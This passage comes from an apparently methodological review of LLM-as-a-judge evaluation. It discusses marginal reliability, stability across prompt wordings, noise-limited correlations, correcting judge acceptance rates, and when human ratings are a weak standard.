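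Choi and colleagues treat low marginal reliability as a sign that a model lacks the basic ability to judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that marginal reliability also depends on how much the texts differ in quality. In Zhu's simulations, a related reliability measure ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on the texts, while the judge's error rate stayed the same.

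The study's results support the objection. Gemini failed on the consistency of SummEval summaries, with a marginal reliability of 0.55, yet its scores there had a correlation of 0.75 with human scores, the highest in the study. On images, every judge had a marginal reliability of at least 0.80, but the correlations with human scores were close to zero.

The second phase compares judges with people on two measures. One is the gap in estimated quality between texts with the highest and lowest scores. This gap was wider for judges than for people in 136 of 140 combinations, perhaps partly because human ratings are noisier. The other is the distance between the judges' and the people's distributions of quality.

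That distance does not depend on which text received which score. A judge that swapped the scores of the best and worst texts could match the human distribution perfectly. On one image criterion, Llama 4 Scout had a distance of 0.33 and a correlation with human scores of -0.02. On the consistency of summaries, GPT-4o had a larger distance, 0.55, but a correlation of 0.61. The plain correlations are therefore better evidence of agreement with people than the distances.

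### Why stability still matters

Choi and colleagues recommend testing consistency before comparing a judge with people, and there are good reasons for that order. When two wordings give a summary different scores, at most one can match the human score. If the verdicts differ on a share $d$ of the items, the average match with people over both wordings is at most

$$1 - \frac{d}{2}.$$

In Bellibatlu and colleagues' coherence test, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same score under both wordings 66.8% of the time. It could therefore match any fixed set of scores at most 83.4% of the time, averaged over the two wordings.

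Random noise limits correlations in a similar way. Let $R_J$ be the share of the variation in a judge's scores that is not noise, and $R_P$ the same share for people. If the noise in the two sets of scores is independent, the observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_J R_P}.$$

*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) applies this formula to people who rated the fluency of language learners. One rater had a reliability of 0.371, and the consensus of 80 raters had a reliability of 0.979. The formula predicts a correlation of 0.60 between them, and the measured correlation was 0.62.

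A stable judge is also easier to correct. Suppose a judge accepts a share $q_1$ of correct answers and rejects a share $q_0$ of incorrect ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the true share of correct answers from the share $\hat{p}$ that the judge accepts:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}.$$

If $q_1 = 0.9$, $q_0 = 0.7$ and the judge accepts 60% of the answers, the corrected estimate is $0.3 / 0.6 = 50\%$. The two rates come from a sample of answers that people have also labelled. Lee and colleagues calculate that, with these rates, about 200 labelled answers can narrow the 95% interval to less than 10 percentage points if the judge scores a very large test set and accepts 30% of it.

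Now suppose that a rewording changes both rates to 0.8. If half the answers are correct, the judge accepts 50% of all answers. Correcting this with the old rates gives $0.2 / 0.6 = 33\%$, which is worse than no correction. The correction therefore works only if the error rates stay the same after rewording, though some individual verdicts can change.

A judge's error rates can also differ between the models under test. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on multiple-choice questions. In biology, one judge's value of $q_0 + q_1 - 1$ was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for the other's. Using one model's error rates for both produced a confident conclusion in the wrong direction. Finding that the judge's verdicts rarely change under rewording would not have revealed this problem.

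The denominator in the correction is the net responsiveness defined earlier, with correct and incorrect answers as the good and bad versions. It is zero for a judge that accepts everything, so no correction is possible. Stability makes a responsive judge easier to calibrate, but it can't add information missing from the verdicts. Subtracting 23 points from every score Llama gave in Tiwari's experiment would remove its average error, but the correlation with human judgments would still be 0.275.

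### When people are a weak standard

Low agreement between a judge and people may also be due more to disagreement among the people than to the judge. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges rating the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning agreed with each other at an alpha of 0.41, while three human annotators reached only 0.09. The judges' correlations with the average human score were 0.16 to 0.33, and the paper concludes that the judges follow a shared model pattern rather than human judgment.

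That conclusion is plausible, but the human scores are too noisy to support it firmly. If 0.09 is the reliability of one annotator, the average of three has a reliability of

$$\frac{3 \times 0.09}{1 + 2 \times 0.09} \approx 0.23,$$

and even a perfect judge would reach a correlation of only about $\sqrt{0.23} = 0.48$. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) makes a similar calculation for workers' ratings of AI output, averaged by occupation. Their reliability was about 0.09, which puts the ceiling near 0.30, although the estimate is itself uncertain.

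People can also agree closely with one another and still be the wrong standard. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that Qwen2.5 32B's scores for the SummEval summaries correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' scores but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers'. Both groups' average scores were reliable, but the experts' scores predicted the crowd workers' no better than Qwen's did.

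The crowd workers' scores varied with the news article but hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, so they are useless for comparing systems. This favours the experts for that purpose, although Narayanan does not claim that either group is right. The experts saw one another's scores before their second round, which could have raised their agreement. Anyone who claims that a judge "agrees with humans" therefore needs to specify which group of humans they mean.

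Disagreement among experts may also help explain the HealthBench result in *Agreement Without Alignment*. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, mostly borderline ones. Han and Kim used the majority verdict and left out ties, which reduced their 799 evaluation cases to about 650. A clearer criterion could probably have mattered most for those ties, but they have no majority verdict to test it against.

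Some of this disagreement seems avoidable. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no measurable difference. Evaluators could make human ratings a better standard by supplying the missing information before collecting them. Where people would still disagree, answers with known errors or objectively checkable results provide a more reliable test of the judge.
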